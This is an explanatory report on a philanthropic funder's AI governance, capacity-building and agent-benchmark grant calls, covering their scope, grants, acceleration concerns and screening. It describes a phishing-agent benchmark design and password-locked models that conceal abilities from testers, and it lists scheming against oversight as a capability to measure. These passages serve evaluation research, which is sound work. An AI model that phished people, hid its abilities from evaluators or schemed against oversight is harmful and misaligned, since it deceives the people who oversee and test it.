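Staff thought AI systems could cause a catastrophe soon, for example within 15 years, because someone misuses them or because people lose control of them. Coefficient Giving gave three examples of the risks it had in mind:

- AI systems that don't share human aims permanently disempower humanity or drive it extinct.
- AI systems help someone develop extremely powerful biological weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or develop them on their own.
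- Technology advances so fast that it destabilises global institutions or the balance of power, perhaps irreversibly.

This boundary excludes much more than studies of biased hiring software. Even an excellent campaign against software that sets quotas for warehouse workers would almost certainly have been ineligible.

But the boundary depended on the scale of the harm, not the subject. Most privacy research was out of scope, yet staff said they wanted privacy-preserving ways for AI companies to be transparent. Research on unemployment so sudden and widespread that it could bring down governments would arguably fall under the third risk, while a study of layoffs at call centres would not. Applicants with borderline topics had to explain the connection to catastrophe themselves.

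One argument for focusing on catastrophic risk is that a catastrophe could affect everyone alive and might leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so even a fairly small reduction in its probability could be worth more than completely solving a lesser problem. The funder also argued that the work was neglected. In 2024 it estimated that philanthropists motivated by catastrophic risk from AI were probably giving less than $200 million a year in total, while philanthropists of all kinds gave roughly $10 billion to reduce climate risk in 2022. Staff acknowledged that the two figures might not be very comparable.

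The estimate of $200 million may have been too low even then. Coefficient Giving later reported that it had committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building, and staff had expected other donors to add more than $50 million. Some of the gap may come from commitments that cover several years. It committed $351 million to the same areas in 2025 and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The argument from neglect is therefore much weaker than when staff drew the boundary, but the argument from urgency is stronger because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they did, potentially within a few years.

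People who work on present harms can reasonably reply that these harms are already happening, so it is much easier to tell whether a policy reduces them. A regulator that has learned to inspect hiring software may also be better prepared to inspect something more dangerous. Humanity AI instead starts by asking who gets a say in how AI is built and used. Its open call covered education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture.

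Coefficient Giving itself has since paid for some of the work that its governance call left out. Mousa's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (2026) announced a different team's call for work on how AI might affect health and prosperity, especially in poorer countries. One possible project was a quarterly tracker of AI's effects on outsourcing jobs. Unlike the governance call, this one was not meant to fund work focused mainly on catastrophic risk. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the expected budget as $10–30 million. The call closed on 21 August 2026, so applicants had only about two months. The team judged proposals by their effects on health and economic outcomes, which would still exclude much research on bias or privacy.

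### Whether the boundary favours insiders

Another complaint is that the boundary selects people as well as topics, because applicants who already share the funder's outlook will find it easiest to write a convincing proposal. Staff more or less conceded part of this. They told applicants that familiarity with the perspective behind the funder's AI grants would probably improve their odds, and provided a reading list of ten named works and a longer list of research. At least four of the ten, including the essay series *Most Important Century*, were by people who worked at Open Philanthropy when they wrote them. None of the ten is mainly a critique of the case for worrying about catastrophe.

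Wang (2026) makes a much more serious accusation in *INVESTIGATION*, published in The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleges that effective altruists in Silicon Valley have made a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI, through a network of philanthropic organisations, research nonprofits, advocacy groups and political action committees. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Coefficient Giving has long had ties to it.

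Even without coordination of that kind, an open call could select for similar views, because staff who judge every proposal honestly may still find familiar reasoning more convincing. Inviting proposals from strangers would be an unlikely way to run a coordinated campaign, though the terms of a call can't show who received the money.

The funder answered that it expected many strong applicants to hold views very different from those of most of its AI staff, who also disagree with one another. Between August 2025 and the call's close, staff added that AI governance was a bipartisan issue and that they welcomed proposals from "across the political spectrum". They did not explain the addition.

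The value of these assurances depends on what an applicant disagrees about. A conservative lawyer who prefers lawsuits to a new regulator could have fitted in easily. A researcher who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe would have had a harder time, but could have proposed to examine the evidence for an important claim about the risk, which staff listed as suitable research. Someone who thinks work on discrimination and surveillance should be funded first had nothing eligible to propose. That is probably unavoidable, since any funder with a definite purpose will turn away people who want it to pursue a different one.

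A funder should worry more about people who share its concern but don't know its literature. A retired arms inspector may understand verification better than anyone in AI governance and still lose a grant to a graduate student who knows the right vocabulary. The reading list helps a little, because outsiders can see what insiders have read. But some of the works on it are very long, and a busy professional may well decide not to bother.

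### Four types of proposal

Applicants also had to choose what type of grant they wanted. The table gives the four types, with examples of projects the funder mentioned.

| Proposal type | Example | What staff looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Research project | A paper on tort law and the most advanced AI | A relevant open question, a realistic scope and usually a lead researcher with a good record |
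| Training or mentorship | The research fellowships at GovAI | A solid record or a compelling case that the programme would reduce catastrophic risk |
| General support | Unrestricted money for an existing organisation | A proven record, sound finances and plans close to past work |
| Other project | A database of AI incidents | Much the same as for training, with lower odds of success by default |

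Staff were willing to fund independent researchers but generally preferred people working with a think tank, university lab or similar institution, which they thought could help plan the research and bring it to an audience. Applicants without a track record needed an especially promising and well-defined project, and staff suggested that they name experienced advisors. These preferences are sensible for any single grant, but across a whole call they favour people who already have research jobs, which may keep newcomers out as much as any difference in outlook does.

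General support had a higher bar than project funding, because staff had to assess everything an organisation did rather than one plan. An organisation that wanted to change direction was better off asking for a project grant. The funder used "organisation" loosely, so a university department or a project hosted by another charity could also ask for general support. Companies could not, although they might occasionally get money restricted to a particular project. Applicants could select several types of grant on the first form, but those invited to write a full proposal had to pick a main one.

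The "other" category covered projects such as conferences, websites that track companies' safety commitments, and bug bounties, which are payments to people who find security flaws. It was not meant for large new institutes, and staff discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad or multiple aims. They believed a new organisation should start with a focused mission and expand only after becoming good at it. They would consider a new organisation if it existed to run one well-defined project. A group that wanted to set up a body to audit AI companies' safety commitments might have been eligible, but probably not if it also planned a fellowship, a magazine and a lobbying office.

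Coefficient Giving has since become much keener on founders. Mousa's call offered $1 million to $10 million for projects, including larger new organisations, which the team was particularly interested in seeding, according to the call. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* seeks founders for whole institutions modelled on aviation's investigators and certification authorities. The head of the funder's AI grantmaking now sees helping to create organisations that ought to exist as part of the team's job.

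The two positions are not quite contradictory, because staff can learn little from a short form about whether a stranger can run an institution, and Project Tailwind's referrals, pitch days and direct outreach should give them more to go on. Even so, the funder's main governance call discouraged ambitious founders for 18 months while Muehlhauser was lamenting how few projects there were. Some of those founders may have stayed away as a result.

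### The capacity-building call

The governance call was mainly for work on governance itself. A different team runs the capacity-building call, through which Coefficient Giving wanted to attract new people to work on risks from transformative AI, including professionals from outside computer science. It also wanted to support people already doing this work and to improve public discussion of the subject.

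A companion call pays for programmes and events on effective altruism, biosecurity, forecasting and several other subjects, according to *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington. This call and its companion together replaced the 2021 outreach call. Anyone whose project would have suited the 2021 call but suits neither of the new ones can use the team's general application.

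The capacity-building call has five categories:

- training and mentorship, such as an online course for software engineers who want to protect advanced AI models from theft
- events, such as a conference for economists on transformative AI
- groups that meet regularly, such as a reading group for engineers in New York (university groups apply elsewhere)
- resources and media, such as a documentary on whether powerful AI systems might scheme against people, with the arguments on each side
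- anything else that builds capacity, such as career advice or shared offices

The team is unlikely to fund a university lab's research in general, but it might pay for a training programme that the lab hosts. It acknowledges that the distinction can be unclear and encourages people who are unsure to apply.

This call is also limited to transformative AI, but people from other fields can take part more easily. Staff said they would be interested in a conference that brought together people from AI safety and AI ethics, where much of the research on bias and fairness takes place. A scholar of algorithmic bias might therefore speak at an event that Coefficient Giving paid for, even though their research was ineligible for the governance call.

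Individuals and organisations can both apply for funding for part-time or full-time projects. There is no fixed grant size. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's science faculty, puts the average grant at around $300,000, with wide variation. It gives no source for this average, and a few large grants to organisations could easily raise it far above what an individual should expect.

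The capacity-building call was still open in August 2026, seven months after the governance call had closed, and staff planned to keep it open until further notice. Coefficient Giving now expects to make most decisions within three months, up from eight weeks when the call opened.

The team believes that capacity-building work has a multiplier effect, because someone who brings several good people into the field can achieve more than they would by doing the research alone. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a March 2026 post by a member of the team, argues that many recent hires at the larger AI safety organisations would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building organisations. It cites the team's surveys and many conversations with people in the field, which suggest that earlier programmes had large and predictable effects on those people. This evidence is relevant,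 but people who entered the field may give a programme too much credit for a decision they would have made anyway. Conversations with them also leave out everyone who took part in a programme and then did something else.

### How the two calls divided training

Training was eligible under both calls, and Open Philanthropy gave BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, as an example in both. It cited BlueDot's AI governance course for the governance call and its courses on governance and technical safety for the capacity-building call.

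The calls differed mainly in subject. The governance team wanted programmes that prepared people for work in its six areas, or that helped people in government and industry understand advanced AI and what they could do about its risks. The capacity-building team covered a wider range of fields, including alignment research, information security and the economics of AI as well as governance. When a proposal suited both calls, the capacity-building team preferred that applicants send it to the governance team. Staff could redirect proposals sent to the wrong team.

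The calls also differed on grant size. The governance team thought other funders should ideally handle projects below $200,000 a year, whereas the capacity-building team explicitly offered small grants to individuals. Neither call covered funding for a degree, an unpaid internship or a career change, but people could apply for that through a separate career development programme.

### A fellowship for government lawyers

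Suppose a nonprofit wants to run a fellowship for 15 lawyers from justice ministries and regulatory agencies. The fellows would spend one day a week for six months studying how liability, licensing and emergency powers might apply to very capable AI. The programme would cost $400,000 a year.

The nonprofit should first check whether the fellowship's topics are within the calls' scope. If most of the sessions were about copyright or biased benefits software, the fellowship would fit neither call. Sessions on what a government could lawfully do if an AI system helped someone attack the power grid would be much closer to what the funder wants.

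The choice of call also depends on what the money would mainly produce. Here the lawyers are there to learn, so this is a training programme, and both calls are possible. If they were there to draft a model statute, it would be a policy project with some teaching attached, and the governance call would be the obvious choice. Law was one of the governance call's six areas, and staff's examples of training programmes included the Wilson Center's Artificial Intelligence Lab, which taught US government employees about AI. The capacity-building call also covers fellowships and lists AI governance among its fields.

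While both calls were open, the stated preference meant that the nonprofit should have applied to the governance call, as a training programme in law. The budget also suited that call.

A few changes would alter the answer. A weekend retreat for law students curious about AI risk would have belonged in the capacity-building call, whose staff gave almost the same example. If the fellows were going to work in the health ministries of poorer countries, on access to medicines that AI had helped discover, Mousa's call would have been the better choice until it closed, because its examples included a policy fellowship inside a government body.

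Since 25 January 2026, the nonprofit would have had to submit the original fellowship to the capacity-building call. In August 2026 that call's guidance still directed overlapping proposals to the governance call, but this can hardly apply while the governance call is not accepting proposals. The nonprofit would need to change the emphasis of its application, because the capacity-building team wants to help people get into work on AI risks, whereas the governance team was willing to fund training that simply helped officials understand AI and its risks. The nonprofit should therefore explain what the lawyers would do differently once they were back at their ordinary jobs.

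## Specifying evaluation research: the calls of 2023 and 2025

Open Philanthropy specified what applicants should produce much more precisely in its two calls on testing AI systems than in its governance call. In November 2023, staff asked for benchmarks for LLM agents and described at length what would make a good one. In February 2025, they asked for harder benchmarks and for work on how to interpret tests and how outsiders could run them. Researchers were much more interested in building benchmarks than in any of the other work the calls covered.

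### Why governance depends on tests

The "if" in an if-then commitment is a capability threshold. A developer might promise to withhold any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until safeguards reliably block such help. Coefficient Giving cited the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, where 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, as a sign of growing interest in the approach. It appeals partly because people who disagree about AI progress can accept the same promise. The promise provides a safeguard in time if dangerous models arrive next year, without restricting developers for now if such models are decades away.

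The value of the promise depends on how accurate the test is. If the test misses a dangerous ability, the developer can release the model and still claim to have kept its word. A false alarm delays a harmless product and will probably make the developer slower to promise anything again. Developers also run many of these tests themselves and have an incentive to play down the risks.

Another problem is that many tests can help rule out a danger but can't confirm it. A model that can't exploit a well-known flaw in a small program almost certainly can't break into a power company, but a high score shows only that the model can manage an early step. By 2025 staff wanted tests that could also "rule in" a risk, meaning that a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm. A developer is unlikely to hold back a profitable model on much weaker evidence.

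Some people doubt that better tests would change anything. A commenter on Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2025 call dismissed the companies' safety frameworks as "safety-washing" and argued that no decision could rest on tests like Cybench, a benchmark of hacking skill. The staff member who had posted the announcement replied that companies were not the main audience, and that voluntary frameworks should not govern releases in the long term. The staff member also called such benchmarks useful but imperfect, and conceded that they would have to become harder and more robust before anyone relied on them. If companies won't act on a test's results, a better test helps only if a government, or someone else with power over them, will.

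### The benchmark call of November 2023

Coefficient Giving defined an LLM agent as a language model combined with a program that carries out the actions the model selects, returns the results to it and does other jobs such as keeping a history. A chatbot that only explains how to book a flight is not an agent by this definition, but the same model becomes part of one when a program lets it operate a browser and book the flight. Applicants had to deliver a suite of tasks in which an agent pursues a goal in an outside environment, along with results from testing at least one agent on the suite.

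Most existing benchmarks consisted of self-contained questions. A few put agents into games, whose connection to real work is debatable, and most of the rest set simple tasks such as cancelling an online order. Even if an agent did all these tasks perfectly, experts could still disagree about whether it could replace an accountant. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, experts who were sceptical of AI risk and experts who were worried about it had predicted the same scores on two well-known question-and-answer benchmarks, so those scores could not settle their disagreement about the danger.

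The call excluded several neighbouring kinds of research:

- better designs for agents, tested on benchmarks that already exist
- benchmarks for a model that only answers in text, without tools
- tests of whether an agent refuses harmful requests when someone tries to trick it
- tests of a model's values, ethics or fairness
- useful applications, such as tools to assist doctors

The call excluded refusals because staff wanted to know how competent an agent is when it doesn't refuse, which matters if someone gets around its safeguards or removes them.

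Staff summed up their priorities as the "three Cs". Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how closely a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Consequential tasks are ones that would matter a great deal if an agent could do them. Staff wanted the hardest tasks to take a typical expert in a common, lucrative profession at least a few hours. A continuous scale is one on which scores rise gradually as agents improve. Staff said they were unsure how to achieve this, because scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%.

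The call's example of phishing, or tricking someone into giving up a password, shows what the priorities require. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, had asked an agent built on GPT-4 to phish a volunteer. The agent researched its target online and wrote a reasonable email, but its fake webpage was unconvincing. An applicant might want to turn this into a benchmark task.

1. Construct validity. A cheap version would have the agent write an email and let another model grade how persuasive it is. That is a poor measure, because a spam filter might block an email that the grader loves. The applicant should have the agent send real messages to volunteers who have agreed to take part but don't know when the attack will come. It is also important to catch misleadingly low scores, as when an agent fails only because the test browser won't load a page.
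2. Consequential tasks. One stolen student password does little harm, so the hardest version should go further. The agent could have to use the password to enter a mock company's network, work out who approves payments and divert one. That would probably take a skilled human many hours, and criminals could run thousands of copies of an agent that did it reliably.
3. Continuous scale. If only the diverted payment counts, agents may score zero for years and then succeed with little warning. The applicant could give partial credit for researching the target, writing a plausible email and copying a login page. Some runs could start halfway through, or the applicant could count how often a human has to help.

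Some of the priorities conflict. Partial credit makes the scale smoother, but a middling score is hard to interpret because an agent might earn most of the points without being able to link the steps. In 2025 staff addressed this by requiring that high scores go only to agents that identified the steps themselves and linked them without supervision.

The phishing task would also be expensive, and volunteers would react to it differently. Staff were willing to give up low cost, objective scoring and exact reproducibility if that improved the three Cs. They would accept a benchmark of ten or twenty tasks, compared with 812 in WebArena, an existing benchmark of web errands. This trade-off seems right if the aim is to persuade sceptics that something important has changed, but it makes small differences between agents' scores unreliable. With ten pass-or-fail tasks, one lucky pass raises the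 score by ten percentage points.

### Why benchmarks got most of the money

The benchmark call led to $25 million in grants, while its companion, on real-world impacts, led to only about $2 million. Ajeya Cotra partly explained the difference in an interview that Wiblin recorded in October 2025 for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. She said the benchmark call attracted many applications because academics were already keen to move from multiple-choice questions to agents. The companion call attracted much less interest, which she attributed to the difficulty of thinking of good measurements other than benchmarks.

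Coefficient Giving had suggested randomised trials of whether LLMs make workers more productive, interviews with people who deploy agents in companies, and large collections of real conversations in which people tried to use LLMs for their jobs. It also wanted experts to forecast what would happen in the world if a benchmark score reached a given level, which would have connected the two calls. Many of these projects need a cooperative company or a large pool of participants. Benchmarks were probably easier to propose, because a university group can build one mostly by itself and other researchers cite the resulting papers.

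Cotra believes benchmarks consistently overestimate how well AI performs in the real world, where tasks are messier. The two calls therefore produced plenty of evidence with this bias and rather little that could correct it. The main exception is LEAP, a panel of AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute asks for detailed predictions, some only months ahead. Cotra thought checking such predictions over time might be the most flexible tool available.

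The detailed instructions took a lot of staff work. Cotra described the benchmark call as by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical call Open Philanthropy had issued up to then. The application form pushed people towards harder and more realistic tasks, even when they believed theirs were hard enough. Cotra was fairly happy with the results, but acknowledged that a sceptic could say Open Philanthropy might have funded twice as much work, spread across ten areas, with much less effort. Several colleagues spent part of their time on the call, and Cotra thought working alone might have been faster.

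The nine grants below account for about $11 million of the $25 million. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* describes the largest. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, defun (2024) criticised two of the others. Another grant, for research on automating AI development, is listed in Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*, an online copy of the grant record.

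| Recipient and project lead | What the benchmark tests | Grant | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, Percy Liang | Cyberattack skills | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
| New York University, Alex Leader, Dan Zhao and He He | Cyber operations | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
| University of Maryland, Yizheng Chen | Cybersecurity | $1,721,079 | Open Philanthropy |
| Princeton, Karthik Narasimhan | Software engineering | $1,045,620 | defun |
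| Princeton, Arvind Narayanan | AI research and development | $863,143 | Longterm Wiki |
| University of Illinois, Daniel Kang | Hacking | $800,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| UC Berkeley, Koushik Sen | Software engineering | $739,866 | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon, Graham Neubig | Web-based office work | $547,452 | defun |
| Straumli, Paul Bricman | Cyberattack skills | $400,000 | Open Philanthropy |

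At least $7.9 million, or nearly a third of the $25 million, went to five groups working on cybersecurity. Hacking suits the call's criteria unusually well because people do it for a living, the worst cases are plainly serious, and a tester can usually tell whether a break-in worked. Staff had also put it first among their ideas in *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, their slides for a November 2023 webinar. They suggested tasks ranging from a standard attack on a website's database to finding previously unknown flaws.

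Some overlap between the five projects is reasonable, since one benchmark may turn out badly and results from independent tests can be checked against each other. But a funder that wants wide coverage can't rely on separate applicants to spread out across topics. It has to reserve money for the gaps or turn down good proposals in crowded areas.

### What changed in the 2025 call

In the February 2025 call, staff kept the emphasis on agents and construct validity, but shifted the focus from broad economic effects to catastrophic risks and asked for much harder evaluations.

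| | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Consequential work, whether useful or harmful | Abilities that a specific route to catastrophe requires |
| Hardest tasks | A few hours or more for a typical expert | Days or more, and challenging for world-class experts |
| Work other than benchmarks | In the companion call | The science of evaluation and access for outside evaluators |
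| Range per grant | $300,000–$3 million | $200,000–$5 million |
| Deadline | None at the start | 1 April 2025 |

For benchmarks, Coefficient Giving was particularly interested in four AI abilities: doing AI research, mastering unfamiliar contests against opponents, undermining human oversight (for instance by scheming or persuading), and carrying out a cyberattack from beginning to end. It included AI research because AI that improves AI could speed up progress beyond society's ability to respond. Staff preferred tests of these abilities to tests of general precursors, so they favored a test of hacking over one of programming.

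Staff had good reason to ask for difficult benchmarks, since one that takes two years to build could well be too easy by the time it is released. When FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, first came out, the best models scored under 2%. By the time staff wrote the call, OpenAI had reported 25% for its o3 model, although the company had access to the benchmark and used much more computing power.

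The science of evaluation covers how to interpret results and predict future ones. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and finds it safely below a threshold. In June somebody writes better software for running the model as an agent, and it can now do the dangerous task. The condition in the if-then commitment is now met without any new training, and nobody has repeated the test. Staff wanted research on how much such improvements add to a model's abilities and when they should trigger a new test. They also hoped that cheap tests might predict the results of expensive ones.

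One method Open Philanthropy liked uses "password-locked" models. Researchers train a model to hide an ability unless the user types a password, then see whether testers without the password can bring the ability out. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can tell which testing methods miss it, which they couldn't do with an ordinary model whose hidden abilities are unknown.

The third area is access for outside evaluators. Developers increasingly need to protect their models from theft, but an evaluator may need close access to test one properly. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer, could let the evaluator's test run on the developer's model without either side revealing its secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, might let a developer prove which model it had tested. Staff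 acknowledged that using these methods on the largest models would require significant breakthroughs. They also invited work on law and institutions, such as legal protection for evaluators.

### A late appeal for other kinds of work

A week before the deadline, a programme officer posted *Evals projects I'd like to see, and a call to apply*. Staff had received many strong proposals for benchmarks, but the post described plenty of "low-hanging fruit" in the science of evaluation and in access, the officer's favourite area. So applicants had again mainly proposed benchmarks, even though this time the same call covered the other work and offered the same grant range for it.

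The post gave four project ideas for access and five for evaluation science. One was to study exactly what information an evaluator needs for each kind of safety assessment, and another was to compare testing by companies, governments and trusted third parties. These ideas are much more concrete than most of the open questions in the call itself. Some applicants would probably have benefited from having them in February, since a week is very little time to assemble a team of cryptographers and lawyers, even if the first form takes under an hour.

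Other specialists agreed that some of this work was a priority. The *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked areas of AI reliability and security research by their importance multiplied by their apparent tractability. Forecasting AI capabilities ranked first, and six of the top ten areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Forecasting is part of the science of evaluation, so it is hard to attribute the shortage of proposals in that area to experts thinking it unimportant.

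Open Philanthropy had stopped taking applications by 14 April 2025 and directed suitable late proposals to the governance call. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark* describes one grant from the evaluations call, which gave $3,390,000 over three years to a team led by Dawn Song. The team planned to test agents on every stage of a cyberattack. The project closely matches what staff had asked for, but it is another benchmark and another cybersecurity project.

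Money for access also came from elsewhere. In February 2025 the University of Illinois received $615,000 for Daniel Kang's research on zero-knowledge proofs in outside evaluations, a grant that Longterm Wiki attributes to the governance call. In June, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, OpenMined received $10,943,400 for secure enclaves for LLM evaluation. The database does not link this grant to any call, and the amount is more than twice the evaluations call's upper limit. It is also over three times the size of Song's grant, so the funder spent heavily on access even though applicants preferred benchmarks.

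Kang's funding also shows why it is hard to total the grants and grantees from a call. In April 2025, about nine months after the 2023 call closed, Good Ventures recorded another $265,000 for Kang's hacking benchmarks and credited it to that call. A total that stops at the closing date would miss this grant, and counting each award as a separate grantee would count Kang twice.

### Government use and saturation

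The clearest achievement of the 2023 call is that governments used some of the benchmarks it paid for. The British and American AI safety institutes ran Cybench and LAB-Bench on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. Cybench consists of multi-step hacking challenges, the hardest of which take people days. LAB-Bench tests biology research skills, such as designing experimental protocols and reading scientific figures. Open Philanthropy made the first grants in 2024, so the institutes adopted the benchmarks quickly. This shows that testers found the benchmarks useful, but not that any result changed a release decision.

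Both benchmarks measure precursors of the dangers that worried staff. Attacking a well-defended target may require finding a serious flaw unknown to the software's makers, which Cybench does not test directly. Good results on LAB-Bench are likewise far from showing that a model could help someone make a weapon.

A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. This was starting to happen by early 2025. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of five LAB-Bench categories, and Coefficient Giving described some relevant benchmarks as saturated or nearly so. Several generations of models have followed, so Cybench and LAB-Bench probably do little to separate the leading models of late 2026. They may still be useful for smaller models, and a surprisingly low score could reveal a mistake in the test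 setup.

Saturation is partly a sign of success, since a benchmark that no model ever solves gives no warning either. But Cotra did not think even perfect scores on every benchmark available in October 2025 would show that an AI could take over the world. Cotra expected researchers to keep replacing saturated benchmarks with harder ones that would saturate too, and thought a convincing alarm would need to measure real-world effects, such as how much faster AI companies were making discoveries.

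Narayanan's group at Princeton has gone through this cycle with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses CORE-Bench as its case study. The notice of Narayanan's grant doesn't name the benchmark it supported, so the money for CORE-Bench may have come from elsewhere.

Making tasks harder doesn't fix poor construct validity. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmark scores reflect accidents of the test environment as well as the ability being measured. An agent may score well because it has learned the test, or badly because of an incidental failure that a person would quickly fix. The paper recommends supplementing benchmarks with open-world evaluations. These lack the usual structure, so critics can easily dismiss them as unscientific, but they may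 reveal new abilities earlier.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers took questions from unpublished conference submissions, so that agents could not have seen the answers, and had the original authors review the papers that the agents wrote. This is much closer to how scientists judge real research than an automatic score, but it takes expert time, and the study covered only two questions. In 2023 staff had said they would accept ten or twenty tasks and human graders for the sake of realism, and these researchers went considerably further.

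### Did the benchmark money make agents more capable?

In July 2024 defun objected that at least two of the benchmark grants had gone to professors who were developing agents. Narasimhan had a stated goal of building intelligent agents that learn from experience, and Neubig had co-founded All Hands AI, which was developing an open-source agent for software development. The call excluded projects whose main aim was a better agent, but a benchmark grant could still free up a laboratory's other funds for agent development, and testing a benchmark requires an agent to run on it.

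Staff had anticipated this in the 2023 webinar. Max Nadeau, who helped draft the call, said there that applicants would put some effort into building a capable agent, since a weak one would understate what existing models could do, but he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

The replies to defun were mixed. One commenter thought it could be fine to pay a researcher for useful work even if they also did harmful work, and noted that a funder can easily check whether a benchmark is good. The commenter added that the grant might even draw attention away from the harmful work, but worried that benchmarks give developers something to aim for, a danger that would grow as AI came closer to having major effects. Overall, the commenter was mildly sceptical of the grants.

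New benchmarks could also speed up AI development, which is a more serious concern than who received the money. If a benchmark measures something valuable, AI companies will want to score well on it, whoever wrote it. The defence is that they would otherwise aim at another benchmark of similar quality, so a new one adds little acceleration while helping everyone else see what AI systems can do. This is plausible for software engineering, where companies have had plenty of other benchmarks to aim at, but less so for abilities that nobody had yet found a good way to measure, and those were the abilities staff most wanted applicants to work on.

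Before the funder opened the 2023 calls, Cotra weighed the risk that the work would bring superhuman AI somewhat sooner. She expected that it would, but thought the benefits were greater. Better measurements might persuade people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and would make it possible to tie precautions to capabilities. Cotra checked this judgment by sending a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for years on reducing existential risk from AI. She wanted to avoid the "unilateralist's curse", in which the most optimistic of many people goes ahead with something that most of the others think harmful.

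In *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs*, Cotra (2023) reported 30 replies. Eleven people were positive about the plan, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by 25 to 18. But many of the supporters were unsure, and 11 of the 30 said their first instinct was to feel torn. Everyone surveyed also belonged to the field that the calls were meant to help, and at least one respondent, Luke Muehlhauser, worked for the funder. The survey is therefore good evidence that Cotra was not acting against the views of close colleagues, but much weaker evidence that those colleagues were right.

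Two people who did not vote against the plan still had doubts. Oliver Habryka leaned positive but thought the answer depended on how much advanced agent research the money would fund. Habryka would have opposed a $5 million training run but thought smaller adjustments to existing models, at under $1 million, seemed fine. Nate Soares had no settled view but feared that tests would give a false sense of security, and thought nobody had a workable plan for what to do once a test showed dangerous capabilities. If that is right, the plan would not bring the main benefit Cotra hoped for, and even a small amount of acceleration would be too much.

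The same argument came up again in 2025, over the proposal to measure how much a model improves with better tools and further training. A commenter on the programme officer's post feared that developers would learn from the results how to make their models more capable, and suggested studying an old model instead. The officer liked that idea too, but replied that researchers could only find out how high the newest models could score by working on those models. The officer would also be surprised if research outside the leading companies had sped up progress much, but said it might still make sense to keep the methods private.

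Benchmarks can also be kept secret. In the 2023 slides, staff suggested that some grantees could reduce the risk by not releasing their benchmarks, and in 2025 they asked for private test questions, mainly to stop models from learning the answers. But the point of the 2023 call was to bring sceptics and worried experts closer together, and sceptics have little reason to trust an alarming score on a test that nobody outside the project can inspect.

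## Screening applications, from first form to grant

A call as broad as the governance one attracts many proposals that staff will never fund and need to reject quickly without losing the good ones. Open Philanthropy asked applicants for very little at first and for more as their chances improved. This probably saved applicants a lot of work, but it also meant that staff made the earliest rejections when they knew least about the projects.

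### The stages of an application

Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on it, assuming the applicant already had a plan. Staff aimed to reply within three weeks and expected to answer most people within one. They usually asked applicants who passed this stage for a full proposal, then decided whether to open a grant investigation. From there, the application followed the funder's usual stages, listed in the last three rows of the table.

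| Stage | Applicant's time | Usual wait | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form | Up to 1 hour | Up to 3 weeks | Programme staff, sometimes with outside advisors |
| Full proposal | 2–6 hours | Up to 3 weeks | Programme staff, sometimes with outside advisors |
| Grant investigation | About 20 hours | 1–3 months | The investigator, who chooses whether to seek approval |
| Conditional approval | Usually none | 1–2 weeks | The investigator's manager and senior leadership |
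| Formal approval and payment | Paperwork | Median of 22–76 days | An outside funding partner |

In 2024, the median wait for payment was 22 days for individuals and most American nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for universities abroad, according to Coefficient Giving. If every stage took the full time listed in the table, an American think tank would have received its money about three and a half to five and a half months after sending the first form, not counting time spent writing the proposal. A foreign university would have waited almost two months longer.

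The plan could change a lot during the investigation, when the applicant and the investigator worked out a final budget. One of the funder's grantmakers, quoted by Coefficient Giving, describes considering both whether a project meets the standard for funding and whether to improve it "by identifying the right goal or bringing in key talent." Applicants could let staff share their materials with other donors. In 2025 Coefficient Giving told applicants that agreeing to this made funding substantially more likely, even though those donors did not act on most of its recommendations.

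Most applicants rejected on the first form got no feedback, because staff expected many forms and preferred to spend their time on the most promising ones. These applicants couldn't tell whether their topic was out of scope, their plan was weak or the reader had missed the point.

Other calls from the same funder offered applicants a little more help. The technical AI safety call began with a 300-word form, according to Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Staff told some applicants to "revise and resubmit" and kept the form open for three months after the deadline to let them do so. After the effective giving call, Basnak published the most common reasons why promising proposals had failed. These included asking for too much money for an early experiment, and proposing a project with modest expected returns that would take three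 years or more to show whether it could do better. A page like this might take a day to write, and everyone who applies later can use it.

### What screening costs applicants

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people fill in the first form, staff invite 150 of them to write full proposals, and 40 get grants. The first form takes one hour and the full proposal takes four.

| | Short form first | Full proposals from everyone |
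|---|---|---|
| First forms | 1,000 hours | None |
| Full proposals | 600 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Total | 1,600 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Applicants' hours per grant | 40 | 100 |

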